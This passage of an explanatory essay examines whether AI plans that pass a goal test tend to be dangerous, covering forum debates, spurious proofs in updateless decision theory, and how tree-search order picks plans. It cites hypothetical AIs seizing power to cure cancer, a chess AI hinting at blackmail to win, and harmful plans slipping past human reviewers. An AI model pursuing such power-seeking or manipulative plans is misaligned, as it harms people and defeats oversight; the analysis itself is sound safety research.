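Wentworth's point about human values is less convincing. A plan needs to describe those values only if it leads to situations where they matter. A soup recipe is safe even if it doesn't tell the cook not to burn the house down. In the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a commenter, tailcalled, gave a medical example. Suppose an AI can act only by choosing a chemical mixture for doctors to inject into a cancer patient. A mixture of tiny robots that take over the world and then research a cure would technically be a solution, but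 it would need an enormous number of coordinated parts, while an ordinary drug is far simpler. If the AI chose badly, it would more likely choose a drug that kills both the cancer and the patient.

If the AI instead acts by uploading a program to a server, it needs a good deal of influence over people before it can treat anyone. Seizing more influence then adds much less to the plan. So the same goal can have a short harmless plan or a short dangerous one, depending on which actions the AI's designers make available.

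### Chess and other hard tasks

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that Raemon's argument would apply to almost any task. He suggested replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, including winning a chess game against a grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time. It clearly fails for chess, since computers beat grandmasters without acquiring anything. Ngo granted that it works for taking over the galaxy, but asked why it would also work for curing cancer.

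Ngo guessed that the argument would fail for the Riemann hypothesis too. Several people in the exchange also grouped the hypothesis with chess, reasoning that pure mathematics is cut off from the physical world.

One of them, DaemonicSigil, thought the danger of a task depends on how hard it is and how entangled it is with the world. Ngo asked why the line between safe and dangerous tasks should fall at that level of difficulty and not at half or ten times that, and DaemonicSigil conceded that nobody knows where it is.

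The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered that chess programs behave well because people can describe every legal move and let the program search only those. A general AI told to win at chess would have other options. Garrett Baker, another commenter, suggested it might recommend lobotomising the opponent. Martin Randall imagined it advising the player to ask their grandmaster opponent about a recent trip to Madrid. The grandmaster, afraid an affair was about to come out, would then lose as gracefully as possible.

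These examples suggest that chess programs are safe because they choose from a restricted set of plans, and that the order in which they consider those plans contributes very little to their safety. The order would matter a lot for an AI that could either make a move or mention Madrid. Ordering plans by description length wouldn't obviously help, because the question about Madrid is one sentence long.

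Ngo accepted that a powerful, goal-driven AI would do undesirable things with almost any task, including chess. He was interested in the first AI able to do a given task. He agreed that a more goal-driven system would do the task better, but doubted that a system had to be that goal-driven to do it very well. His doubt matters more for a satisficer, because it doesn't need the best plan. If a mild plan wins 95% of games and the threshold is 90%, the agent gains nothing from a drastic plan that wins 99%.

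Raemon also considers a simple defence, which is to read the proposed plans and throw out the unfriendly ones. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, thought the rarity of good plans might matter less than people assume. If one plan in 100 is good, picking it out takes about 7 bits of information. If one in ten billion is good, it takes about 33, but he didn't see this as a different kind of problem. Developers could train a model to imitate human judgements of plans and use it to guide the search. The commenter habryka objected that if people need ten hours to judge each plan, finding one good plan among 100 million would take them about 100,000 years. Steinhardt replied that people can also say which of two bad plans is closer to being good, so the search can improve before it finds anything acceptable. He did expect the real requirement to be far above 33 bits, most likely between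 1,000 and 100,000.

Another exchange in the same comments concerns agents that stop at the first plan approved. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million and always approves good ones. If there are 100 harmful plans for every good one, the approved plans will include 10,000 good ones for every harmful one. If there are 10⁵⁰ harmful plans for every good one, the approved plans will include 10⁴⁴ harmful ones for every good one. With the same reviewer, an agent that considered plans in random order would almost certainly choose a good plan in the first case and a harmful one in the second. Steinhardt answered that repeated checks can lower the error rate. The other commenter doubted that they could lower it enough, because checks tend to fail in the same ways.

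### Do trained systems draw plans at random?

Bensinger's fourth reason connects the thought experiment to real AI, and it drew the most argument. Responding to an earlier draft on Twitter, AI researcher Quintin Pope called Bensinger's intuition about *stochastic gradient descent* "wildly wrong". This standard method of training neural networks adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. Pope said this is nothing like choosing at random among all the networks that make few errors.

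Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied in the comments on Bensinger's post that training could still be random sampling, and that Pope's evidence showed only that it samples with a different bias. Pope answered that any process for generating plans fits this description, so to reach Bensinger's conclusion, one has to say which plans the process favours and how this differs from what human learning favours. Pope also saw no reason why plan length in an existing formal language should describe what training does.

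A commenter called dxu objected, asking why an AI whose biases differ from ours should be expected to come up with the same kinds of plans. Pope replied that people's biases also differ, yet people aren't all hopelessly at odds with one another, and that training on human writing gives networks somewhat human-like biases. Kokotajlo sided with dxu and suggested restating the argument to say that human plans come from a distribution shaped by human biology and culture, and that the plans of large neural networks will differ from human plans far more than one person's plans differ from another's. This version may well be stronger, but plan length is no longer part of it.

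A commenter called jacob_cannell also objected to the focus on length. He accepted that trained networks have a strong bias towards simplicity, but argued that it applies to the models of the world and of action that generate plans, whereas Bensinger had weighted the plans themselves. A simple network can produce long plans, just as a short computer program can print a long book. Carlsmith's *Simplicity arguments for scheming* often uses a measure called parameter simplicity, which is based on how much of a network's parameters something takes up. This avoids having to rewrite the network's algorithm in an arbitrary programming language, and training really does have to use parameters sparingly. A developer who found that training favours networks with this kind of simplicity would still have to measure which plans those networks propose first.

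jacob_cannell went further and described language models as "extremely human, not alien at all", because they learn from human text. He added that this doesn't make them safe. Bensinger had anticipated part of this by observing that a system can predict people without resembling them, much as a weather model doesn't have to be a cloud. He also conceded in a footnote that neither random plans nor human ones are a particularly good approximation of what machine learning produces. His point was that people are optimistic about plans because the plans they know are weak or come from human brains, and neither will remain true of AI.

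### Most plans and most goals

Three years later, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (Turner, 2026) that the thought experiment had always relied on assumptions about the AI. He separates two claims that people often confuse. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that most goals give an AI reason to take similar actions, such as seeking power. *Success-conditioned convergence*, a term Turner coined, is the claim that most plans that achieve a given hard goal are dangerous. Bensinger's claim is of the second kind. "Most plans" has no meaning without a way to weight the plans, and weighting them by length assumes something about how an AI picks them.

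Turner accepts that the world limits what an AI can do. An AI that refuses every dangerous plan may succeed less often. How much less often depends on the world, but whether the AI is willing to take that loss depends on the AI. Some tasks, such as torturing everyone forever, have no safe plan, so the danger does lie in the task, but Bensinger isn't talking about tasks like that.

A commenter on Turner's essay defended the original argument with an example from physics. Two containers of gas are joined by an opening with a sliding door. Someone who closes the door will almost never trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because so few of the particles' possible arrangements are that uneven. A device that tracked each particle and moved the door extremely fast could do it, but the count of arrangements still explains well why an ordinary person fails. The count of lethal plans might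 explain an AI disaster in the same way. The commenter left open whether the two cases are alike. They may not be, because developers train AI systems to prefer some plans over others, while a person closing the door doesn't select for any particular arrangement of gas.

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of the paper later published as "Instrumental Divergence", the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the claim about goals by using decision theory to study an agent with random desires. Gallow finds that the agent leans towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more options open, but doesn't find the other tendencies that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had predicted. Gallow argues that we should give no better than even odds that the agent's choices will promote its own survival, improve its intelligence, advance technology or acquire resources. *A timing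 problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even the tendency to preserve one's goals, on the grounds that an agent that gives up a goal can no longer fail at it.

Some readers have objected that Gallow's models contain no action that works like acquiring resources, which puts an agent in a better position to get what it wants later. His result also does little to weaken Bensinger's claim. An agent with random desires may be able to satisfy them by doing very little, but Bensinger starts with a fixed goal that nobody can reach that way. The tendency to leave less to chance may even support Bensinger's claim, if taking control of more of the world is a good way to make a plan reliable. For a satisficer, this would apply only up to the threshold, because the agent stops searching once it finds a plan that is reliable enough.

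## Agents that act on the first proof they find

Bensinger's argument depends on guesses about which plans are short and how often they work. Decision theorists have studied a much simpler agent and can prove that the order of its search determines its action. The agent is a program that has access to its own source code and the code of its world. It searches for mathematical proofs of statements of the form "if I take action a, I get utility u" and acts on what it finds.

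Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who posts on the forum LessWrong as cousin_it, described an agent of this kind in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010). He applied it to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor sets out two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1 million if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. In Slepnev's version the predictor runs the agent's code, so it is always right. The agent can prove from the world's code that taking only the second box yields $1 million and taking both yields $1,000, so it takes only the second.

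Slepnev built on *updateless decision theory*, or UDT, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent that follows UDT chooses as if it were setting the output of its algorithm everywhere the algorithm runs, including inside a predictor. Soares and Fallenstein explain in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that using proofs for this is appealing because the agent doesn't need to be told where its copies are. A proof about what follows from its choice accounts for them automatically.

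The difficulty is that a deterministic program takes exactly one action. Every statement about its other actions concerns something that will never happen.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose the agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, but not both. It is easy to prove from the world's code that if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and that if it takes the $10 it gets $10.

In logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. When P is false, the statement is true whatever Q is, and logicians call it *vacuously true*. So if the agent is going to take the $5, then "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true.

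Now suppose the agent is a satisficer about proofs: it stops at the first proof it finds about the value of taking each note, then compares the two values. If it first proves that it gets $0 if it takes the $10 note, it compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5. The statement it proved is then vacuously true, because it didn't take the $10. The agent has lost $5 without believing anything false. Writers on UDT call such a proof *spurious*, and Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem.

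This shows only that the mistake would be consistent. To see why a spurious proof should exist at all, we need Löb's theorem.

A formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, can express the claim "there is a proof of C in this system". Löb's theorem, in the form given in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, is that whenever the system can prove "if C is provable, then C", it can also prove C. A consistent system therefore cannot prove "if C is provable, then C" for every statement C, even though this only asserts that the system's proofs are correct. The theorem also means that to prove C, it is enough to prove that the existence of a proof of C would make C true.

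A proof that the agent takes the $5 can do exactly that. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof that the agent takes the $5.
2. The agent can't take both notes, so there is also a proof that it doesn't take the $10.
3. There is therefore a proof that "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing".
4. The agent finds this proof before any proof that gives the $10 note another value.
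5. The agent also finds the proof that taking the $5 yields $5.
6. It compares $5 with nothing and takes the $5.

If the system can carry out these steps, it can prove "if there is a proof that the agent takes the $5, then the agent takes the $5". By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that the agent takes the $5. If the system is sound, meaning it proves only true statements, the agent does take the $5.

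Steps 4 and 5 depend on the order of the search. Even if a proof exists, the agent may reach a different one first, so these steps work only if the system can prove from the search order that the agent reaches this proof first. Benson-Tilsen points out that these steps can't always be available, because the same reasoning would then also prove that the agent takes the $10, and the system would be inconsistent.

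### From the order to the action

Benson-Tilsen then calculates what such an agent does under any order. The agent in this model has a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that instantly determines whether a statement has a proof. For each action, the agent goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order, uses the oracle to check each one, and records the first that is provable. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility. If two actions tie, it takes the later one in its list of actions.

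The agent can record only two possible values for an action. If the system can't prove that the agent avoids the action, only the true utility is provable. If it can, every utility is provable, and the agent records whichever it asked about first. The choice therefore depends only on the true utilities and on the first utility that the agent asks about for each action. Applied to the two notes, Benson-Tilsen's theorem gives these results:

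| First value the agent asks about for the $5 note | First value it asks about for the $10 note | Note it takes |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0 | $5 |
| $5 | $10 | $10 |
| $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $0 | $0 | Whichever comes later in its list of actions |

The agents in the first two rows have the same environment, goal and axioms, and rely only on valid proofs. They differ only in which value they consider first for the $10 note. The last row includes any agent that works upwards from the worst outcome, and a tie-breaking rule determines whether that agent takes the $5 or the $10.

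So order can determine an action even when every proof is valid. The theorem doesn't show how often order matters in other searches, because the mechanism needs an agent that reasons about its own decision. The agent in the five-and-ten problem makes its low estimate of the $10 note true by leaving the note on the table, but a program that plans delivery routes can't make a route longer by not choosing it.

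### Valid proofs from a biased search

In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev described an agent that gets its proofs from a separate program, Q. The agent checks each proof. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action.

Slepnev designed Q to look for a proof of one statement, X: "taking the $5 yields $5, and not taking it yields at most $5". If X has a proof, Q finds it and the agent takes the $5. X is then true, since the agent gets $5 and the second half of X is vacuously true because the agent took the money. The proof system can formalize this reasoning, so it can prove "if X is provable, then X". Löb's theorem implies that X is provable, so the agent takes the $5.

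The agent's check doesn't help, because the proof is valid. Vladimir Nesov, who worked on these ideas with Slepnev, observed in the comments that Q differs from an ordinary search only in ignoring natural proofs, which follow the world's code. He concluded that such a program, if an agent takes it seriously, "can argue you into doing anything at all".

Q is malicious by design, but Slepnev worried that a designer might build something similar by accident. Suppose the world runs a long computation before it pays out the $10. The natural proof that the $10 is better must then cover that computation, which makes it longer. The spurious proof doesn't have to, so it stays about as short as before. A search that starts with the actions likely to have shorter proofs may then reach the spurious one first. If the computation ended in a payment of nothing instead of $10, the same search might take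 the $5 because of the same spurious proof. The choice would then be correct, so a correct choice is only weak evidence that the agent found a good reason for it.

Slepnev didn't prove that this would happen to an agent that lists all proofs from shortest to longest. A commenter, orthonormal, asked whether someone could write a world in which such an agent would find a chosen spurious proof first, and Slepnev replied that he didn't know. Another commenter, gRR, tried several constructions, but Slepnev found gaps in the early ones and questioned a step in the last.

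The bad result is much easier to get if the designer can choose the order freely. In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, Vladimir Nesov (2012) imagines a contrived but correct proof system for Newcomb's problem. Its list starts with the statements that taking one box yields nothing and that taking both yields $1,000. An agent that acts on these takes both boxes, which makes the two statements true.

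### Doing what the agent can prove it won't do

Nesov's remedy was a rule that he phrased as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev used it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), where the agent follows three steps:

1. If the system proves that the agent doesn't take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a utility that the system proves would follow from it.
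3. Take the action with the highest utility found.

Slepnev called the first step "playing chicken with the universe." In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the system could prove that taking the $10 yields nothing. It can also prove that taking the $10 yields $10. Both can be true only if the agent doesn't take the $10, so the system could prove that too. The first step would then make the agent take it, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system can't do this, so $10 is the only provable value for taking the $10, and the agent finds it whatever order it searches in.

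The rule has drawbacks. The agent needs the halting oracle, which no real computer can have. If the system can't prove any utility for some action, the second step fails, and Slepnev's instructions for that case are to "break down and cry". He noted that this often happens in games where the players' positions are not symmetric.

Benson-Tilsen adds that the agent seems to sabotage its knowledge of itself, and that it may not keep the rule if it can rewrite its own code. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. The closest equivalent is to take any action that has probability zero, but in one proposed framework this might only raise the action's probability from zero to an infinitesimal.

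Even so, Benson-Tilsen proves that agents of the kind in the table need something like the rule. When the designer knows the possible actions and outcomes but not which action leads to which outcome, the agent is guaranteed the best result only if the first utility it asks about for each action is at least as high as the utility of any possible outcome. If it asks about a lower utility first for some action, there may be a world where that action is best and the agent never takes it.

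### Trying the best outcome first

A second repair builds that strategy into the order of search. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent with a list of outcomes sorted from best to worst. It starts with the best outcome and goes through the actions, checking whether Peano arithmetic proves that the action leads to that outcome. It takes the first action with such a proof. If there is none, it moves to the second-best outcome, and so on. If no action has such a proof for any outcome, it takes a default action.

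With the two notes, the agent starts by looking for a proof that an action yields $10. Suppose it checks the $5 note first. Taking that note provably yields $5, so the proof system could prove that it yields $10 only by proving that the agent doesn't take it. But the agent would then take it, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore has no such proof. The agent next looks for a proof that taking the $10 note yields $10, finds one and takes the note. It stops there, so it never checks whether the $10 note provably yields nothing.

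This agent stops at its first success, as a satisficer does, but it also gets the best outcome it can prove is attainable. It plays chicken without a separate rule. If the system proved that the agent avoids some action, it would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, which the agent checks first.

The procedure is closely related to *modal UDT*, which Slepnev introduced in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. The modal logic used here has a symbol for "it is provable that". According to Fallenstein's *From halting oracles to modal logic*, Slepnev's original agent collects every provable statement that links an action to an outcome, then picks the one with the best outcome, rather than searching down from the best outcome. Both methods lead to the same outcome, because the first statement that the downward search can prove also has the best outcome on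 the full list. The modal version also makes the agent's choice computable in many simple worlds, since the provability questions become formulas that an ordinary program can evaluate.

The guarantee applies only when the agent is reasoning about itself. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, three actions, High, Med and Low, are worth 3, 2 and 1, and the procedure must find the best action for a different program, which always chooses Low. Peano arithmetic proves that this program doesn't choose Med, so it also proves that choosing Med would yield 3. If the procedure considers Med before High, it wrongly names Med as the best action, even though it considers the outcomes in the right order.

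The procedure also needs a finite list of outcomes and a proof system strong enough for the agent's world. Peano arithmetic may be too weak when other agents are searching for proofs about what this one will do. One variant uses a stronger system for each successive search, but according to *PA 100 cannot always predict modal UDT*, an agent that always takes the same action can outperform this variant in some worlds.

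### What a limit on proof length changes

Slepnev's 2010 agent examined every proof up to a fixed length and only then took the action with the highest utility it had found. It had no oracle and didn't play chicken. If the limit is long enough to include the natural proofs, the agent finds a proof that taking the $10 note yields $10, so a spurious proof that it yields nothing does no harm. The agent also can't find a spurious proof that taking the $5 note yields $100, because it would then take that note and receive only $5, which would show that its proof system was unsound.

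Because the agent looks at every proof within the limit, the order in which it finds them doesn't matter. Slepnev later called the limit a "magic constant", since nothing in the world's code determines what it should be. If a spurious proof falls within the limit and the natural proof falls outside it, the agent finds only the spurious one. Removing the limit and stopping at the first proof brings back the original problem.

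Nesov's 2012 post combines a limit with the chicken rule. Suppose the natural proofs are at most L symbols long and the agent lists proofs from shortest to longest. Any spurious proof it finds before them is also at most L symbols long. Combining that spurious proof with the natural proof for the same action gives a proof, at most slightly longer than 2L, that the agent doesn't take the action. So the agent only needs to search for such proofs up to a little beyond 2L and take the action if it finds one. This needs no oracle, but the designer has to know L.

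Slepnev removed that requirement in *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012). His agent accepts the first proofs it finds, notes the length L of the longest, and then searches proofs up to length 10^L for one showing that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action. The method fails if the natural proof is exponentially longer than the spurious one, although Slepnev hadn't found a problem where this happens. It is also far too slow to run, because even if L is only 100 symbols, the second search covers proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ symbols.

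A commenter on the halting-oracle post wondered whether proof length could directly separate spurious statements from natural ones. Slepnev answered that someone could defeat such a test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. The length of a proof depends on the formal system, much as the length of a program depends on the programming language.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* raises a more basic difficulty. In its example, action 2 always yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise. Peano arithmetic is consistent, so action 1 ought to be the better choice. The agent takes action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that doing so yields 10.

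Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then there is a proof that action 1 yields 10, and anyone can turn a record of the agent's successful search into a proof that it takes action 1. Together these prove that the payment is 10, and so that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, in which case action 1 pays 0. This argument can be carried out in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Changing the order of search would not help, because Peano arithmetic contains no proof of any length that action 1 yields 10.

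## How tree search orders plans

Proof-searching agents are mostly theoretical. Software that plans deliveries or solves puzzles more often searches a tree of actions. The root of the tree is the starting situation, each branch is an action, and each node is the situation that a series of actions leads to. To *expand* a node is to work out which nodes can be reached from it with one more action. A plan that passes the acceptance test is a path from the root to a node where the test succeeds. Planning researchers call such a node a goal. The rule for choosing which node to expand next determines the proposal order.

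Suppose a hospital robot has to take a tray of blood samples to the laboratory, and the test checks only that the tray has arrived. The robot can leave the ward in three ways. After the first step, each route has only one way forward.

| Route | Steps | Battery used | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 2 | 1 unit per step | 0.94 | Dead end, because the lift is broken |
| Corridor | 12 | 1 unit per step, 12 in all | 0.05 | The samples arrive |
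| Fire door | 3 | 3 units per step, 9 in all | 0.01 | The samples arrive, but the alarm goes off and staff evacuate the building |

The corridor is the intended solution and the fire door is a shortcut. The probabilities come from a model trained on the robot's past journeys, nearly all made when the lift still worked.

### Four standard searches

*Breadth-first search* expands the tree level by level. It checks the first step of every route, then every second step, then every third step, where it reaches the laboratory through the fire door. It returns this shortcut after searching only a quarter of the way down the corridor.

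*Depth-first search* follows one route to its end before it tries another. If the program lists the routes in the same order as the table, the search tries the lift, backs out of the dead end, and follows the corridor for 12 steps to the laboratory. It returns the intended solution without trying the fire door. If the fire door came above the corridor in the list, the search would return the shortcut. *Uninformed Search Strategies*, part of an online AI textbook, points out that depth-first search doesn't define the order of a node's branches, so somebody has to choose one. Poole, Mackworth and Goebel (1998), in *Computational Intelligence*, add that the goal has no influence on the search until the search happens to reach it.

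*Iterative deepening* runs depth-first search with a limit of one step, then two, then three, and so on. With a limit of three, it goes three steps down the corridor, turns back, tries the fire door and finds the laboratory. It returns the shortcut even though the corridor comes first in the list. Like breadth-first search, it finds the shallowest goal, but it needs much less memory because it stores only the route it is following.

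*A\* search* (pronounced "A-star") dates from 1968 and takes costs into account. It gives each node a score f = g + h, where g is the cost of reaching the node and h is an estimate of the remaining cost, and it expands the node with the lowest f. Here h is the battery the robot would need to drive straight to the laboratory over a smooth floor. The fire-door route gets closer to the laboratory at each step, and its scores are 3 + 4 = 7, then 6 + 2 = 8, then 9 + 0 = 9. The corridor first leads away from the laboratory, so after two steps along it the robot has used 2 units of battery and h is 8, which gives a score of 10. A\* reaches the laboratory through the fire door, at a score of 9, before it expands any more of the corridor.

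So only depth-first search returns the intended solution here, and only because of how somebody ordered a list.

### What the guarantees cover

When breadth-first search or iterative deepening returns a plan, it is guaranteed that no plan with fewer steps passes the test. Both therefore have a *short-plan bias*, a tendency to reach plans with few steps first. This bias doesn't always favour shortcuts. If the laboratory were next door to the ward, the shortest plan would probably be the intended one.

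A\* returns a plan of least cost as long as h is *admissible*, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining cost. The score of an unfinished route is then never higher than the total cost of any plan that completes it. When A\* picks a finished plan with a score of 9, every other route scores at least 9, so none of them can lead to a plan that costs less.

Both guarantees hold in the hospital. The fire door is the route with the fewest steps and the lowest battery use, but neither measure includes the alarm. If the hospital counted an evacuation as 20 units, the fire-door route's total would be 29 and A\* would choose the corridor. A\* would also choose the corridor if snow outside raised the fire-door route's battery use from 9 units to 15, but the robot would take the fire door and set off the alarm once the snow melted.

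*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot truck that must reach a factory but leaks oil on every square it crosses. A beaver might want to reach a tree or some wood, a raccoon might want to wash its hands in a fountain, and neither will cross an oily square. If the truck takes the direct route, all three of these goals become impossible. The truck can clean up to three squares, and a plan that uses this ability well leaves only one goal out of reach. Klassen and colleagues add the animals' lost goals to the plan's cost, so that an ordinary cost-minimising planner finds the better plan.

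The designers have to include the beaver in the planner's model before they can penalize plans that block its way. Klassen and colleagues suggest that planning researchers have overlooked incomplete goals partly because people write planning problems by hand for specific tasks, often without the symbols needed to represent side effects. If the hospital's model of the building has no symbol for the alarm, the designers can't penalize plans that set it off.

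Many practical planners don't even guarantee a least-cost plan. Gerevini and Schubert (1996), in *Accelerating Partial-Order Planners*, studied a planner called UCPOP, which uses A\* to choose which unfinished plan to work on. It estimates a plan's remaining cost partly by counting the conditions the plan hasn't yet met. This estimate can be too high, because one step may meet several conditions. Gerevini and Schubert accepted the overestimate, partly because a planner that favours nearly complete plans tends to finish sooner. That suits a satisficer, but the first plan it finishes may not be the least-cost one.

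### Ties and lists

Suppose a route through the hospital kitchen also used 9 units of battery and upset only the cook. A\* could return either that route or the one through the fire door without breaking its guarantee, and the result would depend on how it broke the tie.

Ties are common in A\*. *Solving Flood-It Puzzles* (2026), which applies A\* to a colour-filling game, explains that the scores are often small whole numbers while the list of nodes waiting to be expanded is very long, so many nodes share a score. The inventors of A\* let programmers settle ties arbitrarily. Programmers now commonly prefer the node with the lower h and, if nodes are still tied, either the one that joined the list first or the one that joined it last.

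This choice can greatly change how long the search takes. Fukunaga (2026), in *Expansion Counts under Standard A\* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau*, describes a grid where the start lies between a corridor to the goal and a dead-end room, and every open square has the same f. The two entrances also have the same h. The search expands 10 squares under the first-in rule, which sends it into the corridor, and 27 under the last-in rule, which sends it through the whole room. Swapping the grid's rows and columns reverses the result, because the program still lists moves in the order up, right, down, left. Fukunaga's formula gives counts of 204 and 10,406 for a larger version of the grid. Fukunaga also proves that among nine standard tie-breaking rules, none is always at least as good as another.

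Both rules return the same plan in this example, since only one route leads to the goal. The choice of rule matters when the search has a time limit. With a limit of 20 expansions on the small grid, only one of the rules would find the plan. *Evaluation of Baseline Methods for IDD-based SSD External Memory Search* (2026), which tested planners for ten minutes per problem, notes that first-in and last-in rules may solve different sets of problems within the limit.

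The order in which a designer lists an action's requirements, or preconditions, can matter too. UCPOP is a *partial-order planner*, which starts with an incomplete plan and repairs its flaws one at a time. A flaw may be a precondition that no step meets yet, or a step that might undo another step's work. By default UCPOP repairs the newest precondition first, so the one it repairs next depends on the order in which it added each new step's preconditions to its list. Version 4 of UCPOP added them in the opposite order from version 2, so Pollack, Joslin and Paolucci (1997) ran their experiments in both orders, with ten strategies for choosing flaws, in *Flaw Selection Strategies For Partial-Order Planning*.

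On 33 basic problems, reversing the preconditions made little difference to how the strategies compared. It made much more difference in two other sets of problems:

- In Tileworld, an agent has to fill holes with tiles. To fill a hole, it must be at the hole and holding a tile. With the preconditions in the default order, several strategies tried to plan a trip to the hole and then from the hole to a tile, and got lost among the many tiles and locations. With the order reversed, the same strategies planned to fetch the tile first. One of them, Gerevini and Schubert's ZLIFO, went from clearly behind the leading strategy to level with it.
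- In Trains, a planner has to move goods between cities. Here ZLIFO solved the second of three problems in the default order but failed in the reverse order. Only two of the ten strategies solved both of the easier problems in reverse, and none solved the hardest in either order.

Pollack and colleagues agreed with an earlier suggestion that newest-first strategies sometimes work well because designers tend to list the most restrictive preconditions first. The order therefore reflects some of the designers' knowledge of the problem, even if they never meant it as an instruction.

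These experiments measured the size of the search and didn't compare the finished plans. A partial-order planner has to repair every flaw eventually, so working on one flaw first doesn't rule out any solution. But every run had a limit, either on time or on the number of partial plans (100,000 for Tileworld and Trains, 10,000 for the basic problems). A planner that reaches its limit returns no plan.

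Some planners deliberately let designers control the order of the search by ordering the list of methods. *FAPE* (Bit-Monnot, Ghallab and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner for tasks that a designer has broken down into smaller ones, often with several methods for each. On fully hierarchical problems, it tries the methods in the order the designer listed them and keeps to each one until it proves that the method can't work. The planner still makes other choices, such as how to resolve a conflict between two steps. The hospital could list the corridor above the fire door, but the robot would still use the fire door and set off the alarm whenever the corridor was closed.

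### Levin tree search

A designer can use a trained model's predictions to set the order. The model acts as a *policy*, which gives a probability to each possible next action. Multiplying these probabilities along a path gives the probability of the whole path.

A tree search that always expands the most probable node first may never reach a goal, even one with a reasonable probability, as Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues prove in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018). For example, a tree might split in two at the root, with probability 1/2 on each side. The left side is an endless chain with only one way forward at each node, so every node on it has probability 1/2. The right side keeps splitting evenly, so a goal two steps from the root on that side has probability 1/4. The search always has another node of probability 1/2 to expand on the left, so it never reaches the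 goal.

*Levin tree search* solves this by expanding nodes in increasing order of

depth / probability.

The nodes on the endless chain now have costs of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and so on, while the goal has a cost of 2 / (1/4) = 8, so the search finds the goal after at most four steps down the chain. The rule adapts Levin's program search, replacing running time with depth and 2^(−length) with the policy's probability.

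In the hospital, dividing length by probability gives 3/0.01 = 300 for the fire-door plan and 12/0.05 = 240 for the corridor plan. Levin tree search therefore returns the corridor plan, even though it is four times as long. The search first tries the broken lift, which has a value of about 2, and explores two steps of the fire-door route before returning the corridor plan.

A small change in the model's probabilities can change the result. The corridor plan is four times as long as the shortcut through the fire door, so it needs more than four times the probability to come first, and it has five times. If the model gave the shortcut a probability of 0.013 instead of 0.01, the shortcut's length divided by its probability would fall to about 231, and the search would return it instead. A reviewer who knew the rule, the map and the test would still need to know the model's probabilities quite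 precisely to predict what the robot would do.

Levin tree search also has a limit on how long it can take. If a goal at depth d has probability π, the search expands at most

1 + d/π

nodes before it reaches a goal. (This is the tidier form in Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2023), *Levin Tree Search with Context Models*; the 2018 paper counts the root as depth 1.) To see why, let c be the cost of the cheapest goal. Costs only rise along a path, so every node that the search expands up to that point has a cost of at most c, and its depth is at most c times its probability. Now take the nodes where the explored branches end. Their probabilities add up to no more than 1, so their depths add up to no more than c. Every expanded node except the root lies on the way to one of these ends, which gives a total of at most 1 + c. For the hospital the limit is 241 nodes, and the search actually expands 17.

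The limit is on how long the search takes to find a plan that passes the test. As with A\*, it doesn't guarantee anything the test doesn't check.

Orseau and colleagues tested Levin tree search, with a neural network as the policy, on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. It solved every level, as did LAMA, an established planner that uses estimates of the remaining distance and doesn't insist on the shortest solution. Levin tree search's solutions averaged 39.8 moves, and LAMA's averaged 51.6. Both programs worked on the same levels with the same test, so they must have returned different passing plans on many levels. The levels contain no unwanted shortcuts, so the experiment shows that the search method affected the plans, but not that it affected harm.

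The network had learned only from the easier levels, and it guided the search poorly on the hard ones. Levin tree search expanded about 6.6 million nodes in total, about 3.9 million of them on just two levels. A good plan that the policy considers nearly impossible comes very late in the order, because the search divides by the plan's probability when ranking it. Mixing 1% of random choice into the policy cut the total to about 5 million nodes.

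Orseau, Hutter and Lelis describe a solver that improves its own policy by solving the problems it can, adjusting the policy so that the search would reach those solutions sooner overall, and then trying the remaining problems. They want solvers to find some solution quickly, without trying to find the best one. If a faulty test accepted shortcuts as the first solutions, this kind of training could make matters worse by bringing similar shortcuts forward in later searches.

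*Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) describes a newer version that in effect starts a search from every node in the tree and divides the effort among these searches according to a set of weights. If the weights pick out useful intermediate points, the search can be much shorter. In the best case, two such points reduce a search of a million steps to roughly 2,000. The weights also affect the order in which the search considers plans, so the designer has to get them right too.

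### Searching a language model's thoughts

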